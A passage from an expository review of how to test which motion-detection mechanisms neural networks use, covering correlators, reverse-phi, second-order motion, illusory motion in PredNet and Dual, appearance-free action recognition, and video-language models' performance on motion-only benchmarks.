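Another simple test needs no fitted model. Shifting one of the plaid's gratings by half a cycle makes a light stripe always meet a dark one at the centre of the blob. The two linear responses then oppose each other, and their combined amplitude falls to 0.87 |sin θ|. This never reaches the threshold, so the blob unit stops responding, whatever the plaid's direction. A unit that detects each component's motion regardless of its phase before combining them would keep responding.

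## Which stimuli tell one motion mechanism from another?

To design a probe, the experimenter lists the mechanisms that could explain a network's behavior, works out how each would respond to various stimuli, and uses the stimuli for which the predicted responses differ. For example, a blob-shaped filter and a unit that detects each component's motion separately respond differently when one of a plaid's gratings is shifted by half a cycle. A single drifting grating would not distinguish them, because both would respond to it.

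Four candidate mechanisms cover many of the cases that arise with motion. A correlator, or the equivalent opponent energy detector, compares brightness across space and time. A rectifying correlator makes the same comparison after discarding the sign of the contrast, so that light and dark count equally. A feature tracker finds a conspicuous shape, such as an object's outline, and follows its position regardless of its brightness. A single-frame cue, such as the direction a car faces, involves no motion detection but can be mistaken for it on ordinary footage.

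| Stimulus | Correlator | Rectifying correlator | Feature tracker | Single-frame cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-phi (a spot steps and inverts) | Opposite direction | Direction of the step | Direction of the step | No direction |
| Three-point pattern | Zero on average | Zero, unless it blurs the input first | No shape to follow | No direction |
| Second-order motion | Zero on average | Direction of movement | Direction of movement, if the moving region stands out | No direction |
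| Shape made of random dots | Motion differs inside the shape | Motion differs inside the shape | No outline in any one frame | No shape |
| Still picture, held still | Zero | Zero | Zero | A response, if the picture contains the cue |

### Reverse-phi

In reverse-phi motion, a pattern swaps light for dark each time it moves. Inverting frame 2 turns a₂ into −a₂ and b₂ into −b₂, so the output of the correlator y = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂ becomes

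a₁(−b₂) − b₁(−a₂) = −y.

The output therefore reverses exactly for any pattern. If a light spot at a becomes a dark spot at b, then y = −1, E_right = 0 and E_left = 4. An ordinary light spot that steps from b to a gives the same values.

A feature tracker or a rectifying correlator would still follow the spot to the right. A detector that multiplies signals only within separate light and dark channels wouldn't respond, because the light channel has a signal only in frame 1 and the dark channel only in frame 2, making every product zero. People, macaques, flies and the units of MotionNet all show the reversal.

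### When inverting a grating moves it backwards

Reverse-phi tests often use gratings, which can ruin the test. Take a grating of equally wide black and white bars that repeats every 30 degrees of visual angle. Inverting it puts a white bar wherever a black one was, which is the same as shifting the whole grating by half a period, or 15 degrees. If the grating steps 3.9 degrees to the right and inverts, the new frame is identical to one in which it stepped

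3.9 − 15 = −11.1 degrees,

that is, 11.1 degrees to the left. It also matches a rightward step of 18.9 degrees, but the leftward step is shorter. Any accurate tracker that picks the shortest match will therefore signal leftward motion, with no correlator inside it. Both mechanisms predict a reversal, so observing one can't distinguish them.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) documented this error in tests of 50 trained models of the fly's visual system. 49 of them "reversed" when the step was a quarter of a period, but that stimulus is identical to the same grating drifting backwards at the same speed.

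Adding a third brightness level doesn't fully solve the problem. In the version that Dhawan examined, every other stripe stays grey while the rest switch between black and white. None of the 836 inverted frames matched a shifted copy of the corresponding ordinary frame. But the switch also changes the frame's average brightness. Subtracting that average leaves the original two-level grating at half the contrast, with the same backward match, so a network that ignores overall brightness could still detect that match.

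Making the bars unequal in width isn't enough either. Inverting thin white bars on black gives thin black bars on white, which no shift can reproduce, but the grating's main frequency component still moves by half a period. A pattern that doesn't repeat, such as random dots or a single edge, is safer. If each pixel is randomly black or white, the inverted frame is the exact negative of the previous frame at the true displacement and unrelated to it at all others, so a tracker that matches brightness finds no good match in either direction. Rideaux and Welchman's reverse-phi test of MotionNet used scattered dots, so it avoided this error.

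Even then, a reversal doesn't prove that the network multiplies pairs of inputs. A network whose first layer responds only to a narrow band of spatial frequencies turns any pattern into something close to a grating. If later layers track the peaks in that layer's output, inversion will shift those peaks by about half a cycle, and the network's output may reverse for the same reason as before. In this case, the repetition is part of the network's mechanism rather than a flaw in the stimulus.

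### FlyNet and approaching objects

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested reverse-phi with approaching objects instead of gratings. Its network, FlyNet, has 45,669 model neurons and 1.51 million connections that follow the wiring of a fly's visual system. Training FlyNet to estimate optical flow adjusted only 734 free parameters.

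In the test, a textured sphere or cube flies towards the viewer and either hits or narrowly misses. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate the probability of a hit from 5,768 model T4 and T5 cells, the fly's detectors for moving light and dark edges. They then inverted the object's contrast every 0.33 seconds. Across 50 trajectories, the estimated probability of a hit dropped sharply at each inversion and recovered before the next. Errors in the decoded position and velocity rose at the same moments. Longer intervals brought all these measures back towards normal.

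A correlator would produce this pattern. As an object approaches, its edges move outwards. Each inversion flips the correlation between the frames before and after it, so the correlator signals contraction until both of the frames it compares come after the inversion.

The sudden change in brightness could also have disturbed the decoder. FlyNet kept its accuracy when Garcia-Duran and colleagues made the frames flicker, which counts against this explanation. However, the flicker was random noise, not a full inversion of the object.

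A further experiment tested the correlator explanation more directly. The researchers averaged the correlator's output over neighbouring pairs of points, with a as the inner point and b as the outer one, so that expansion gives a positive value and contraction a negative one. Without access to FlyNet, they then searched for a texture that minimised this value during a collision course. When they put that texture on the object, the estimated probability of a hit fell to about 0.3. A texture that maximised the same value kept the probability above 0.8. Since both textures came from the same kind of search, optimisation alone can't explain the drop.

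The researchers also used FlyNet's gradients to find textures that made it classify a collision as a miss. These textures pushed the correlation close to its value under reverse-phi. Starting from such a texture, the researchers searched for the nearest one that restored the correct answer. This texture was as far from the training textures as the misleading one, so unfamiliarity didn't cause the failure.

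Together, these experiments are good evidence that the pair correlation affects the decision, but they don't show that it is the only signal involved. A lower hit probability is also not the same as detecting movement in the opposite direction. The results come from a single FlyNet, which the researchers made by combining the weights of two trained models.

### Patterns that a correlator cannot detect

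To test whether a network uses more than pairs, an experimenter can build a pattern in which every relevant pair correlation is zero but a correlation among three points is not. Start with a row of pixels that are each randomly +1 or −1. In every later frame, set each pixel to the product of its own previous value and that of its left neighbour. For the two points a and b, this means b₂ = a₁b₁. The four combinations of a₁ and b₁ are equally likely:

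| a₁ | b₁ | b₂ | a₁b₂ | a₁b₁b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Both of the correlator's products, a₁b₂ and b₁a₂, average to zero, while the triple product a₁b₁b₂ is always 1. The correlator's products also average to zero at longer delays, because each later pixel is the product of an even number of pixels from any earlier frame. Multiplying that product by one more pixel from the same frame leaves an odd number of pixels, so at least one stays unpaired and the average is zero.

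A motion energy unit gives the same average response to this pattern as to pure noise, because its output depends only on pairs of pixels. A unit that computes a₁b₁b₂ − a₁b₁a₂ averages 1 on the pattern and −1 on its mirror image. Each frame on its own is random pixels, so no single frame reveals the direction.

Presenting a clip and its negative is another way to check for three-point sensitivity, because inverting the contrast of the whole clip changes the sign of triple products but not of pair products.

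A response to the pattern does not prove that a unit multiplies three inputs, however. Suppose a unit adds a₁ and b₁, squares the sum, and passes the result to an ordinary correlator. One of the correlator's products is then

(a₁ + b₁)² b₂ = 2b₂ + 2a₁b₁b₂,

which averages 2. Blurring followed by a nonlinear step has turned the triple into a pair. A response to the pattern thus rules out a correlator or energy detector with linear inputs, but leaves several alternatives. Garcia-Duran and colleagues' evidence concerns pairs, and patterns like this could show whether FlyNet also responds to triples.

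### Second-order motion

In second-order motion, contrast or texture moves but no difference in average brightness does. A simple version multiplies random pixels by a drifting pattern of contrast:

s(x, t) = n(x, t) [1 + m cos(2π(fx − ωt))].

Here n is +1 or −1, drawn independently for each pixel and frame, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how much the contrast varies. Bands of strong and weak contrast drift across the screen, but every point is equally likely to be light or dark. A correlator multiplies independent values of n, so its output averages zero.

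Rectification makes the motion visible. The absolute value of s is the term in square brackets, an ordinary drifting grating. Suppose that a and b are a quarter of a cycle apart, and the grating moves a quarter of a cycle between frames. After subtracting the mean, the correlator's output is

m²(cos² φ + sin² φ) = m²,

whatever the starting phase φ. *Seeing Things in Random-Dot Videos* (2019) makes the same point: a linear detector can recover first-order motion, in which brightness itself moves, but needs an additional rectifying step for second-order motion.

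A fair test must keep brightness differences out of the stimulus. If the screen or the network's preprocessing compresses bright values more than dark ones, high-contrast regions will be slightly darker on average, and an ordinary correlator can detect their motion. Moving the contrast pattern over a fixed texture can also leave chance differences in brightness, so redrawing the pixels in every frame is safer.

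Sun, Nishida and colleagues built Dual, a network with separate pathways for first-order and higher-order motion. As *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* describes it, the first-order pathway applies motion energy filters to greyscale video. The higher-order pathway passes colour video through five convolutional layers before applying similar filters. Those layers can rectify, so the filters receive signals about texture and contrast as well as brightness. A recurrent stage then combines the outputs of the two pathways to estimate optical flow.

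The training data appear to matter as much as the extra pathway. According to the same account, Sun, Nishida and colleagues found that sensitivity to higher-order motion depended on training with clips of untextured objects and of objects with non-diffuse materials, such as shiny ones. This makes sense because reflections slide over a shiny object's surface as it moves, so tracking brightness alone would give the wrong velocity. Training on such objects would therefore favor learning other signals.

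### Object boundaries and surface texture

*Visual motion processing and human tracking behavior* (2016) describes a theory by Lu and Sperling that adds a third system to these two. It slowly follows the positions of important features on a map of what stands out in the scene, much like the feature tracker above. An experimenter can separate this system from motion energy by making an object's outline move one way while its surface texture signals motion the other way.

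In *Do CNNs Trained on Self-Motion Videos Develop Sensitivity to 1st- and 3rd-order Motion?*, Zhu, Serre and Warren (2024) used this approach to test DorsalNet, the network trained to estimate self-motion from simulated video. They had already tested how people adjust their heading when following a virtual crowd of textured objects. The texture signalled motion either in the same direction as the objects' boundaries or opposite to it. People mostly followed the boundaries, with a weaker influence from the texture.

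When the texture moved coherently, both people and DorsalNet responded more strongly if it moved with the boundaries than against them. The difference disappeared for both when the texture's displacements were too small or too large to give coherent motion. Blurring the boundaries increased the effect of texture direction in people but not in DorsalNet. This would be expected if people track boundaries and rely more on texture when the boundaries are hard to see, while DorsalNet relies on motion energy throughout.

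In a follow-up with more networks, *Comparing a Dual-stream Architecture with Single-stream CNNs to Simulate Vision*, Zhu, Serre and Warren (2025) fine-tuned DorsalNet, three other 3D convolutional networks and a motion energy model to estimate the heading and speed of a group of textured objects from 12 frames. They also tested SlowFast, which has one stream for slow changes and fine detail and another for fast changes and coarse detail. In people, blurring weakened the response only when texture and boundaries moved in opposite directions. In the single-stream networks and the motion energy model, it weakened the response in both conditions. SlowFast also failed to reproduce the human pattern.

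The researchers conclude that the single-stream networks work much like motion energy detectors. Both studies are conference abstracts, which report significance tests but not the size of most effects. In the fine-tuning clips, each object's texture moved with its boundary, so fine-tuning did little to favor tracking boundaries separately. Training on clips where they move differently might give a different result.

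### Shapes made of moving dots

Random dots can hide an object completely in every frame of a video. If some dots move with the object and the rest move with the background, the object is visible only while the video plays. A network that finds the object must combine information across frames.

*Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) uses such videos to compare 40 trained optical-flow models with Simoncelli and Heeger's 1998 motion energy model. The motion energy model applies filters tilted in space and time, then combines their outputs according to the intersection of constraints. Simoncelli and Heeger chose its weights to explain the responses of individual neurons. The flow models instead extract features from two frames and match them.

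For each motion model, the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained a segmentation network on 901 realistic synthetic videos to turn the motion estimates into an outline of the moving object. They then tested it on 100 new videos and on versions of these with the same underlying motion but made of 500 dots, each lasting eight frames. The score is the area where the predicted and true objects overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

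| Motion model | Original videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow, best version on dots | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet2-SD | 0.828 | 0.377 |
| PWC-Net, best version on dots | 0.729 | 0.347 |
| RAFT, best version on dots | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++, best version on original videos | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GMA, best version on original videos | 0.895 | 0.054 |

Many of the models that did best on ordinary videos were among the worst on dots. Older flow models generally did better on dots than newer ones, apart from GMFlow, and the choice of training data had no clear effect.

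To compare the models with people, Tangemann and colleagues showed 12 participants one-second videos of a shape made of dots moving across the screen, then asked them which of two shapes they had seen. The participants clearly outperformed every flow model, many of which were near chance. The motion energy model did as well as the best participants.

The motion energy model's success is easier to interpret than the flow models' failure. No single frame shows the shape, so a model can score well only by using motion. A bad score could mean that a model relies on appearance, or that features learned from textured surfaces respond poorly to isolated dots. The motion energy model also uses more than two frames, which helps average out noise. Giving a flow model more frames, or covering the moving surfaces with dense random texture, would help separate these explanations.

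Another experiment suggests that the architecture isn't the whole explanation. The researchers implemented the motion energy model as a convolutional network, so they could train its filters together with the segmentation network. Fine-tuning the filters in both stages raised the score on ordinary videos from 0.759 to 0.804 but lowered the score on dots from 0.600 to 0.468. Training all the filters from scratch gave scores of 0.593 on ordinary videos and only 0.027 on dots. A network can have the structure of a motion energy model without learning motion filters that work on dots.

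### Still pictures that appear to move

Some still pictures seem to move. In the best-known example, Rotating Snakes, rings of repeating black, blue, white and yellow elements appear to turn. A correlator outputs zero for any picture that stays still, because its two products are then equal. It can signal motion only if something makes them unequal, such as an eye movement, the picture's sudden appearance, or a faster response to some elements than to others.

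Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, reported that PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video, could reproduce illusory motion from a still image. PredNet's design follows predictive coding, a theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and passes on only the errors. The training footage came from cameras on the caps of people walking around Disney World.

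Watanabe and colleagues gave PredNet 20 identical copies of the picture, had it predict the following frames, and used an optical-flow algorithm to measure movement between the predictions. The predicted rings turned in the direction people see. Control pictures with the elements rearranged, in which people see no motion, produced little or no predicted motion. The network needed about 400,000 training frames before it showed the effect, ten times as many as it needed to predict the rotation of a real propeller. They took these results as support for the idea that predictive coding helps cause the illusion.

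In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kosaka and colleagues (2022) tested one of the same trained networks on 1,500 pictures. With one flow algorithm, the average predicted motion was 0.71 for motion illusions and between 0.035 and 0.052 for the four groups of ordinary photographs and paintings. But PredNet also predicted strong motion in small parts of a few ordinary pictures where people see none.

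The researchers cut out two of these patches and repeated each one 24 times around a circle. Three people, including two of the study's authors, saw the circles rotate slowly and agreed on the directions. PredNet had evidently detected patterns that can contribute to an illusion, though it also predicted motion in settings where people don't see any.

*Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, the page where the researchers distribute their trained weights, reports that a bug made the original training video repeat frames. The page also provides a network trained on corrected video.

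Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, started from a corrected network and confirmed the original result, so the bug can't be the only cause of that result. The network also predicted the right direction for a second colour illusion. But it predicted no rotation for a greyscale version of Rotating Snakes, which people see moving.

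Kirubeswaran and Storrs also tested an explanation based on response delays. If brighter or higher-contrast elements simply produce faster responses, some neighbouring pairs of elements should appear to move against the overall rotation. They showed PredNet one pair of bars at a time. Three of the four colour pairs and two of the four grey pairs produced significant motion, always in the direction of the illusion. This agrees with human data and with a theory that combines response delays with reverse-phi. However, they found no simple delays in PredNet's internal units like those recorded in the brain.

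The most serious problem is that ten new copies of PredNet, trained on the same video but from different random starting weights, varied widely in whether they reproduced Rotating Snakes and in the motion they predicted for simpler versions. None predicted motion for the greyscale picture, and training another ten networks on greyscale video didn't change this. If predictive coding were enough to cause the illusion, the networks should reproduce it much more reliably. The earlier study can't show whether the illusion appears reliably across networks, because it ran all 1,500 of its pictures through one trained network.

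*Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* tested ten motion-estimation models on the Rotating Snakes illusion, imitating the conditions under which people see it. The illusion was shown in greyscale, blue–yellow and red–green. The picture stayed still, appeared suddenly after a blank screen, or jumped by 15 to 120 pixels to imitate an eye movement. Control pictures contained the same elements in a different order. The paper also used pictures that really rotated to check whether the models could represent rotation, and all but one did.

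The score was the correlation between a model's flow field P and the rotation R that people see:

ρ = Σ P · R / (‖P‖ ‖R‖).

The sum runs over all locations. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means rotation in the opposite direction. A uniform sideways flow scores zero because it agrees with the rotation on one side of the ring and opposes it on the other. The imposed jump therefore can't produce a positive score by itself, although it can hide a weak rotation by increasing ‖P‖.

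Most models scored near zero. For the jumping pictures, they mainly signalled the direction of the jump. Only Dual, the network with a higher-order pathway, showed partly coherent rotation in the expected direction, and only for the greyscale and blue–yellow versions. Its scores for the control pictures were near zero, and reversing the illusion reversed its response, so it wasn't simply biased towards one direction of rotation.

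The flow decoded from Dual's first-order pathway alone showed almost no illusory rotation. Adding the higher-order pathway produced some, and the recurrent stage strengthened it. Retraining Dual with either pathway removed greatly weakened the effect, as did leaving both the clips of untextured objects and those of non-diffuse objects out of training, but every version still estimated real rotation accurately. Two other models, RAFT and ME-Attention, responded much less like people than Dual did, even after training on the same data.

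These comparisons suggest that the illusion in Dual depends on more than ordinary motion energy. They are weaker evidence about human vision, because Dual often signalled the opposite rotation for the red–green version, which most people see turning the same way as the others. The main comparison also used only one published set of weights for each model. Given the results with PredNet, training several copies of Dual from different starting weights would be an obvious next test.

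## Does a video-recognition network use motion or appearance?

A network may be able to recognize the action in a video without detecting motion. One frame of a person in a pool is usually enough to identify swimming, so high accuracy on ordinary video doesn't show that the network used motion. To test whether it did, experimenters change either the motion or the appearance of a clip and measure how far accuracy falls. Each kind of change has side effects that could also explain the fall.

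| Probe | What it removes | What it keeps | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing one frame | All movement | The look of that frame | A clip with no change at all is unfamiliar, and other frames may have been more informative |
| Shuffling the frames | Their order | The look of every frame | Jumps and flicker |
| Reversing the frames | The original direction of movement | Every frame and the speed of movement | Some actions look the same backwards |
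| Changing the visual style | Colour and texture | Movement | Outlines stay visible, and the new textures are unfamiliar |
| Appearance-free video | Shape, colour and texture in any one frame | An estimate of the movement | The noise is unfamiliar, and the estimate contains errors |

The correlator y = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂ responds differently to each of the first three probes. If frame 2 repeats frame 1, y is 0. Reversing the two frames changes y to −y. A random order gives y and −y equally often, so the average is 0. In a longer clip, shuffling also puts distant frames next to each other, which turns smooth movement into jumps and flicker that ordinary training videos rarely contain. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the lost order or the added flicker.

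Playing a clip backwards adds no flicker, because neighbouring frames stay neighbours. This test is most useful when reversal turns one action into another. Push-ups look much the same in both directions, so an unchanged label would be little evidence of whether the network uses direction. Something-Something-v2 (SSv2), a collection of clips of people handling objects, has separate classes for moving something from left to right and from right to left. A network that uses direction should swap these two labels when the clips are reversed, while one that relies on which side of the object the hand is on should keep the same label. A swap is stronger evidence of using direction than a drop in accuracy is, because unfamiliar input alone is unlikely to produce exactly the opposite label.

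### Freezing a clip without making it unfamiliar

In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of losing motion from the side effects of freezing a clip. They tested C3D, a network whose filters span time as well as space, on 16-frame clips. Replacing each clip with 16 copies of one frame reduced C3D's accuracy from 79% to 54% on UCF101, which covers 101 human actions, and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics, which covers 400.

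To make the frozen clips more like the video C3D normally processes, the researchers trained a generator network to turn one frame into a 16-frame clip. The training used no action labels and aimed to make C3D's internal responses to the generated clip match those to the real one. The generator could add plausible movement, but it had no information about how the person in that clip had actually moved. On UCF101, it reduced the accuracy gap from 25 points to 9.

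To correct for the choice of frame, the researchers then generated clips from several candidate frames and kept the one that gave C3D its most confident prediction. This selection does not use the order of the frames. With both corrections, the gap fell to 6 points on UCF101 and from about 15 points to 5 on Kinetics. Most of the original drop therefore came from the side effects of freezing, not from the loss of the clip's own motion.

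For about 40% of the classes in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics, accuracy without the real motion came within one point of the original. Removing the real motion lowered accuracy most for push-ups and juggling. It mattered least for walking a dog and playing paintball, probably because the dog or the equipment identifies the action.

The experiment is not enough to show that C3D failed to learn to use motion for the classes where the gap closed, as Huang and colleagues conclude. The generator had learned what movement usually goes with a scene, so it could add arm movement to a picture of a juggler, and C3D could then have used that movement. The 6 points estimate how much accuracy depends on motion that can't be predicted from a single frame, not how much C3D uses motion in general.

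Frame selection can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to motion. When the researchers used the correct label to pick the frame, accuracy on Kinetics was 11 points higher than on the original video. They saw nothing special about the chosen frames and suggested a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit quirks of a network. The method also isn't strictly black-box, because training the generator to match C3D's internal responses requires C3D's gradients.

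### Measuring static and dynamic bias

A drop in accuracy gives one number for the whole network. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) instead recorded internal units to test whether their responses depend on static information, which one frame can provide, or dynamic information, which requires several. They made two kinds of clip pairs. A dynamic pair shows the same clip in two visual styles, with different colours and textures but the same movement. A static pair has the same style and frames, but with the frame order shuffled.

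If a unit responds to movement, its responses to the two clips of a dynamic pair should rise and fall together across many pairs. For unit i and a shared factor F, the correlation is

ρᵢ(F) = Cov(zᵢ, z′ᵢ) / √[Var(zᵢ) Var(z′ᵢ)],

where zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the unit's responses to the two clips. Let S_F be the mean of this correlation over the N units in a layer. (The published formula has a sum, but only a mean fits the stated score of 1 for pairs of identical clips.) The number of units assigned to factor F is then

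N_F = N exp(S_F) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical)].

Kowal and colleagues applied this to SlowOnly and FastOnly, the two streams of SlowFast trained separately. SlowOnly takes 8 widely spaced frames, and FastOnly takes 32 closely spaced ones. The table gives the shares for the last layer after training on three datasets. The remaining share belongs to the identical pairs.

| Training set | SlowOnly, dynamic | SlowOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static |
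|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| SSv2 | 28.2% | 30.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

Only FastOnly trained on SSv2 has a dynamic share larger than its static share. The low dynamic shares for Diving48 are surprising, because the dataset's creators designed it so that a single frame would not be enough to identify the dive.

The formula calculates these percentages from correlations between responses, not by counting units. Even if responses to dynamic pairs were uncorrelated, it would assign them at least 15.5% of the layer. SlowOnly's shares on Kinetics imply mean correlations of about 0.37 for dynamic pairs and 0.95 for static pairs. The 0.95 correlation means that shuffling the frames barely changed the pattern of responses.

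The dynamic score may also reflect static shape. Changing the style alters colour and texture but leaves outlines in place, so a unit that responds to a diver's outline in a single frame would respond similarly to both clips of a dynamic pair. This may partly explain why C2D, which filters each frame separately, had about as large a dynamic share as several networks whose filters span multiple frames.

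Kowal and colleagues also sorted individual units by whether their static and dynamic correlations exceeded 0.5. Single-stream networks other than FastOnly contained mainly units that were static or both static and dynamic. Many units in SlowFast's fast stream were only dynamic. Connections from that stream raised the dynamic share in the slow stream by 3.3 percentage points.

In a further experiment, networks trained and tested on shuffled frames were less accurate than networks trained on ordered frames, and the gap was much larger on SSv2 than on Kinetics or Diving48. Training on shuffled frames avoids the usual confound of shuffling, which is that the network has never seen the flicker it introduces. However, this experiment measures how well a network can do on a dataset without frame order, not whether a network trained on ordered frames uses that order.

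### Appearance-free video

Appearance-free video removes the static information instead of the motion. Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, converted all 13,320 clips of UCF101 this way:

1. Fill a frame with random coloured pixels.
2. Use RAFT, an optical-flow network, to estimate how each point moves between two frames of the real clip.
3. Move the noise pixels by that flow to make the next frame, and fill any uncovered places with the original noise.
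4. Repeat for every pair of frames.

Each frame on its own is noise, but a viewer who plays the clip can see a person moving. Small choices in how the clips are made matter, as they did for MotionNet. Ilic and colleagues copied whole pixels because alternatives such as blending neighbouring pixels left artefacts, which in the worst cases showed the actor's outline in a single frame.

To check for remaining static cues, they trained an image classifier on single frames. It reached 65.6% accuracy on the original frames but only 1.1% on the noise frames, about chance for 101 classes. On optical-flow maps it reached 29.4%, because a flow map shows the outline of whatever is moving. A network that takes optical flow as input can therefore recognise some actions from shape alone.

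Ilic and colleagues trained networks on the appearance-free clips before testing them. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, trained networks only on ordinary clips, then tested them on appearance-free ones. Both studies used the same five actions, so chance accuracy is 20%. The first two columns below come from Kumar and Giese, and the last from Ilic and colleagues.

| | Ordinary clips | Appearance-free, without training on it | Appearance-free, after training on it |
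|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 94.7% | 33.7% | 55.1% |
| SlowFast | 90.9% | 30.5% | 70.2% |
| X3D-M | 95.5% | 24.9% | 71.5% |
| E2S-X3D (X3D with an optical-flow stream) | 99.7% | 52.4% | 90.8% |
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 89.8% |

The studies differ in pretraining and test clips, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. But SlowFast gains about 40 points and X3D-M about 47. These networks can learn to recognise actions from movement, but training on ordinary video evidently did little to make them learn this in a form that works on noise.

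The networks may have scored low in the middle column because appearance-free clips lie outside their training data. A network might have useful motion features that fail only because the texture is unfamiliar. The gains after training don't show whether this is so, because training could have adapted existing features or created new ones. People managed without training on such clips, but Kumar and Giese note that their participants may have adapted during the test, while the networks' weights stayed fixed.

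When the camera is still, the noise clips also reveal the actor's silhouette, because the actor moves against a still background. This cue has little to do with the action's motion pattern. To break up the still background, Kumar and Giese made a second version from 500 sparse dots, each of which disappears after eight frames and reappears elsewhere. Accuracy fell to 78.7% for people, 42.1% for E2S-X3D and between 20% and 23% for most other networks.

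The paper's own network, CG2-X3D, had the highest accuracy, with 68.4% on the noise clips and 64.3% on the dots. It combines an ordinary video stream with an optical-flow stream and reduces the flow signal wherever neighbouring directions disagree. To measure agreement, it scales the flow vectors in a 9 × 9 pixel window to length 1, averages them, and takes the length of the result. This length is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are random. Without this step, accuracy on the dots fell to 33.5%.

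On ordinary clips, the video stream alone scored 95.5% and the full network 94.8%, so adding the flow stream did not help. The flow stream alone scored 76.9% on ordinary clips and 60.9% on the dots. High accuracy on ordinary clips therefore did not show whether the network could use motion, even though its accuracy on the dots depended on the flow stream.

Dunnhofer and colleagues trained decoders on natural clips and tested them on appearance-free ones. Decoders trained on the activity of video networks fell to chance, but those trained on recordings from monkey cortex did not. The recordings came from 131 sites in two monkeys watching 300-millisecond clips. On natural clips, the same video networks had predicted late cortical responses better than image networks did. A closer match to the brain on natural clips therefore did not mean that the networks represented motion independently of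 appearance.

### Video-language models

Video-language models, which answer questions about a video in words, have done even worse on some motion-only clips. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 clips that hide words, objects or scenes in moving noise. For words and objects, the noise inside the shape moves in the opposite direction to the noise outside. Six people identified 98% of the content on average. Every model scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, and a grader that accepted paraphrases also gave 0%. One passage of the paper reports 85.7% accuracy on words above a certain signal-to-noise ratio, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

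A model may fail because it receives too few frames. Three people scored 59.4% on the clips at 10 frames per second and 0% at one frame per second. Upadhyay and colleagues tested four models at rates from 1 to 30 frames per second, and all scored 0% at every rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the four, so too few frames could still explain its score.

The researchers also tested whether the noise itself was the problem. They used a standard optical-flow algorithm to find the boundaries between regions of different motion, then drew those boundaries onto the noisy frames. GPT-4o then scored 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 51.5%. Evidently, both models could name many of the hidden shapes despite the unfamiliar noise once a static outline replaced the motion. They still scored below 4% on the moving scenes, so those clips may be difficult for other reasons too.

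InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B still scored 0% on new clips after up to 30 training passes through as many as 1,100 similar ones. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architectures can't extract information carried only by motion, but their other training experiment makes this less certain. They trained V-JEPA 2 to detect whether a noise clip contained a hidden shape, and it reached only 52.3% on the 100 training clips, where chance is 50%. A large network can usually memorise 100 examples, so the training procedure may have failed. Joseph and colleagues also found units with clear direction tuning in V-JEPA 2. The action networks that learned from appearance-free video had thousands of training clips.

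Point-light displays show a moving person as a few dots on the joints. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the correct action from three options. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between about 34% and 41%, close to the 33% expected by chance. Two people averaged 93%. But the models received only eight consecutive frames of 128 × 128 pixels, about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, and Gemini received them as a single grid of still pictures. The low scores may therefore be due as much to missing input as to an inability to use motion.

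Point-light displays don't fully remove appearance either. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) notes that people can detect an upright figure from the dots in a single frame. Newer Gemini models could also recognise the body in such a frame, but tilting it by 20 degrees disrupted their answers.

Two tests control for other shortcuts. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) shows one object moving left, right, up or down and randomises where it starts and stops, so that its position reveals less about its direction. It also varies which answer letter stands for which direction, and trains a linear decoder on the model's internal responses. If the decoder finds the direction but the model picks the wrong letter, the model has detected the motion but failed to connect it to the answer. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) uses three-second clips at 30 frames per second, in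 which only movement reveals text, three-dimensional objects or human actions. The scores from SpookyBench and the point-light test cover no models released in 2026, so newer models may do better. A fair comparison would need to give them enough frames, since people could not identify anything in SpookyBench at one frame per second.

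## When do artificial stimuli misrepresent a network trained on natural video?

A network trained on traffic footage has never processed white noise or a drifting grating. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the statistics of the probe stimuli and the training data. It can make the results of even a flawless experiment misleading, because reverse correlation estimates the network's average gradient over the noise, which may point in a different direction from its average gradient over natural video.

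### A unit that noise almost never activates

Suppose a unit's filter has 25 weights of 1/5 each, covering five neighbouring pixels in each of five frames and shifting one pixel to the right per frame. In white noise where each pixel has a standard deviation of σ, the 25 pixel values are independent, so the linear response also has a standard deviation of σ. In a video with the same pixel contrast that shows a smooth surface moving right at one pixel per frame, the 25 values are nearly equal. The linear response is then about 25 × 1/5 = 5 times the surface's brightness, and its standard deviation is about 5σ.

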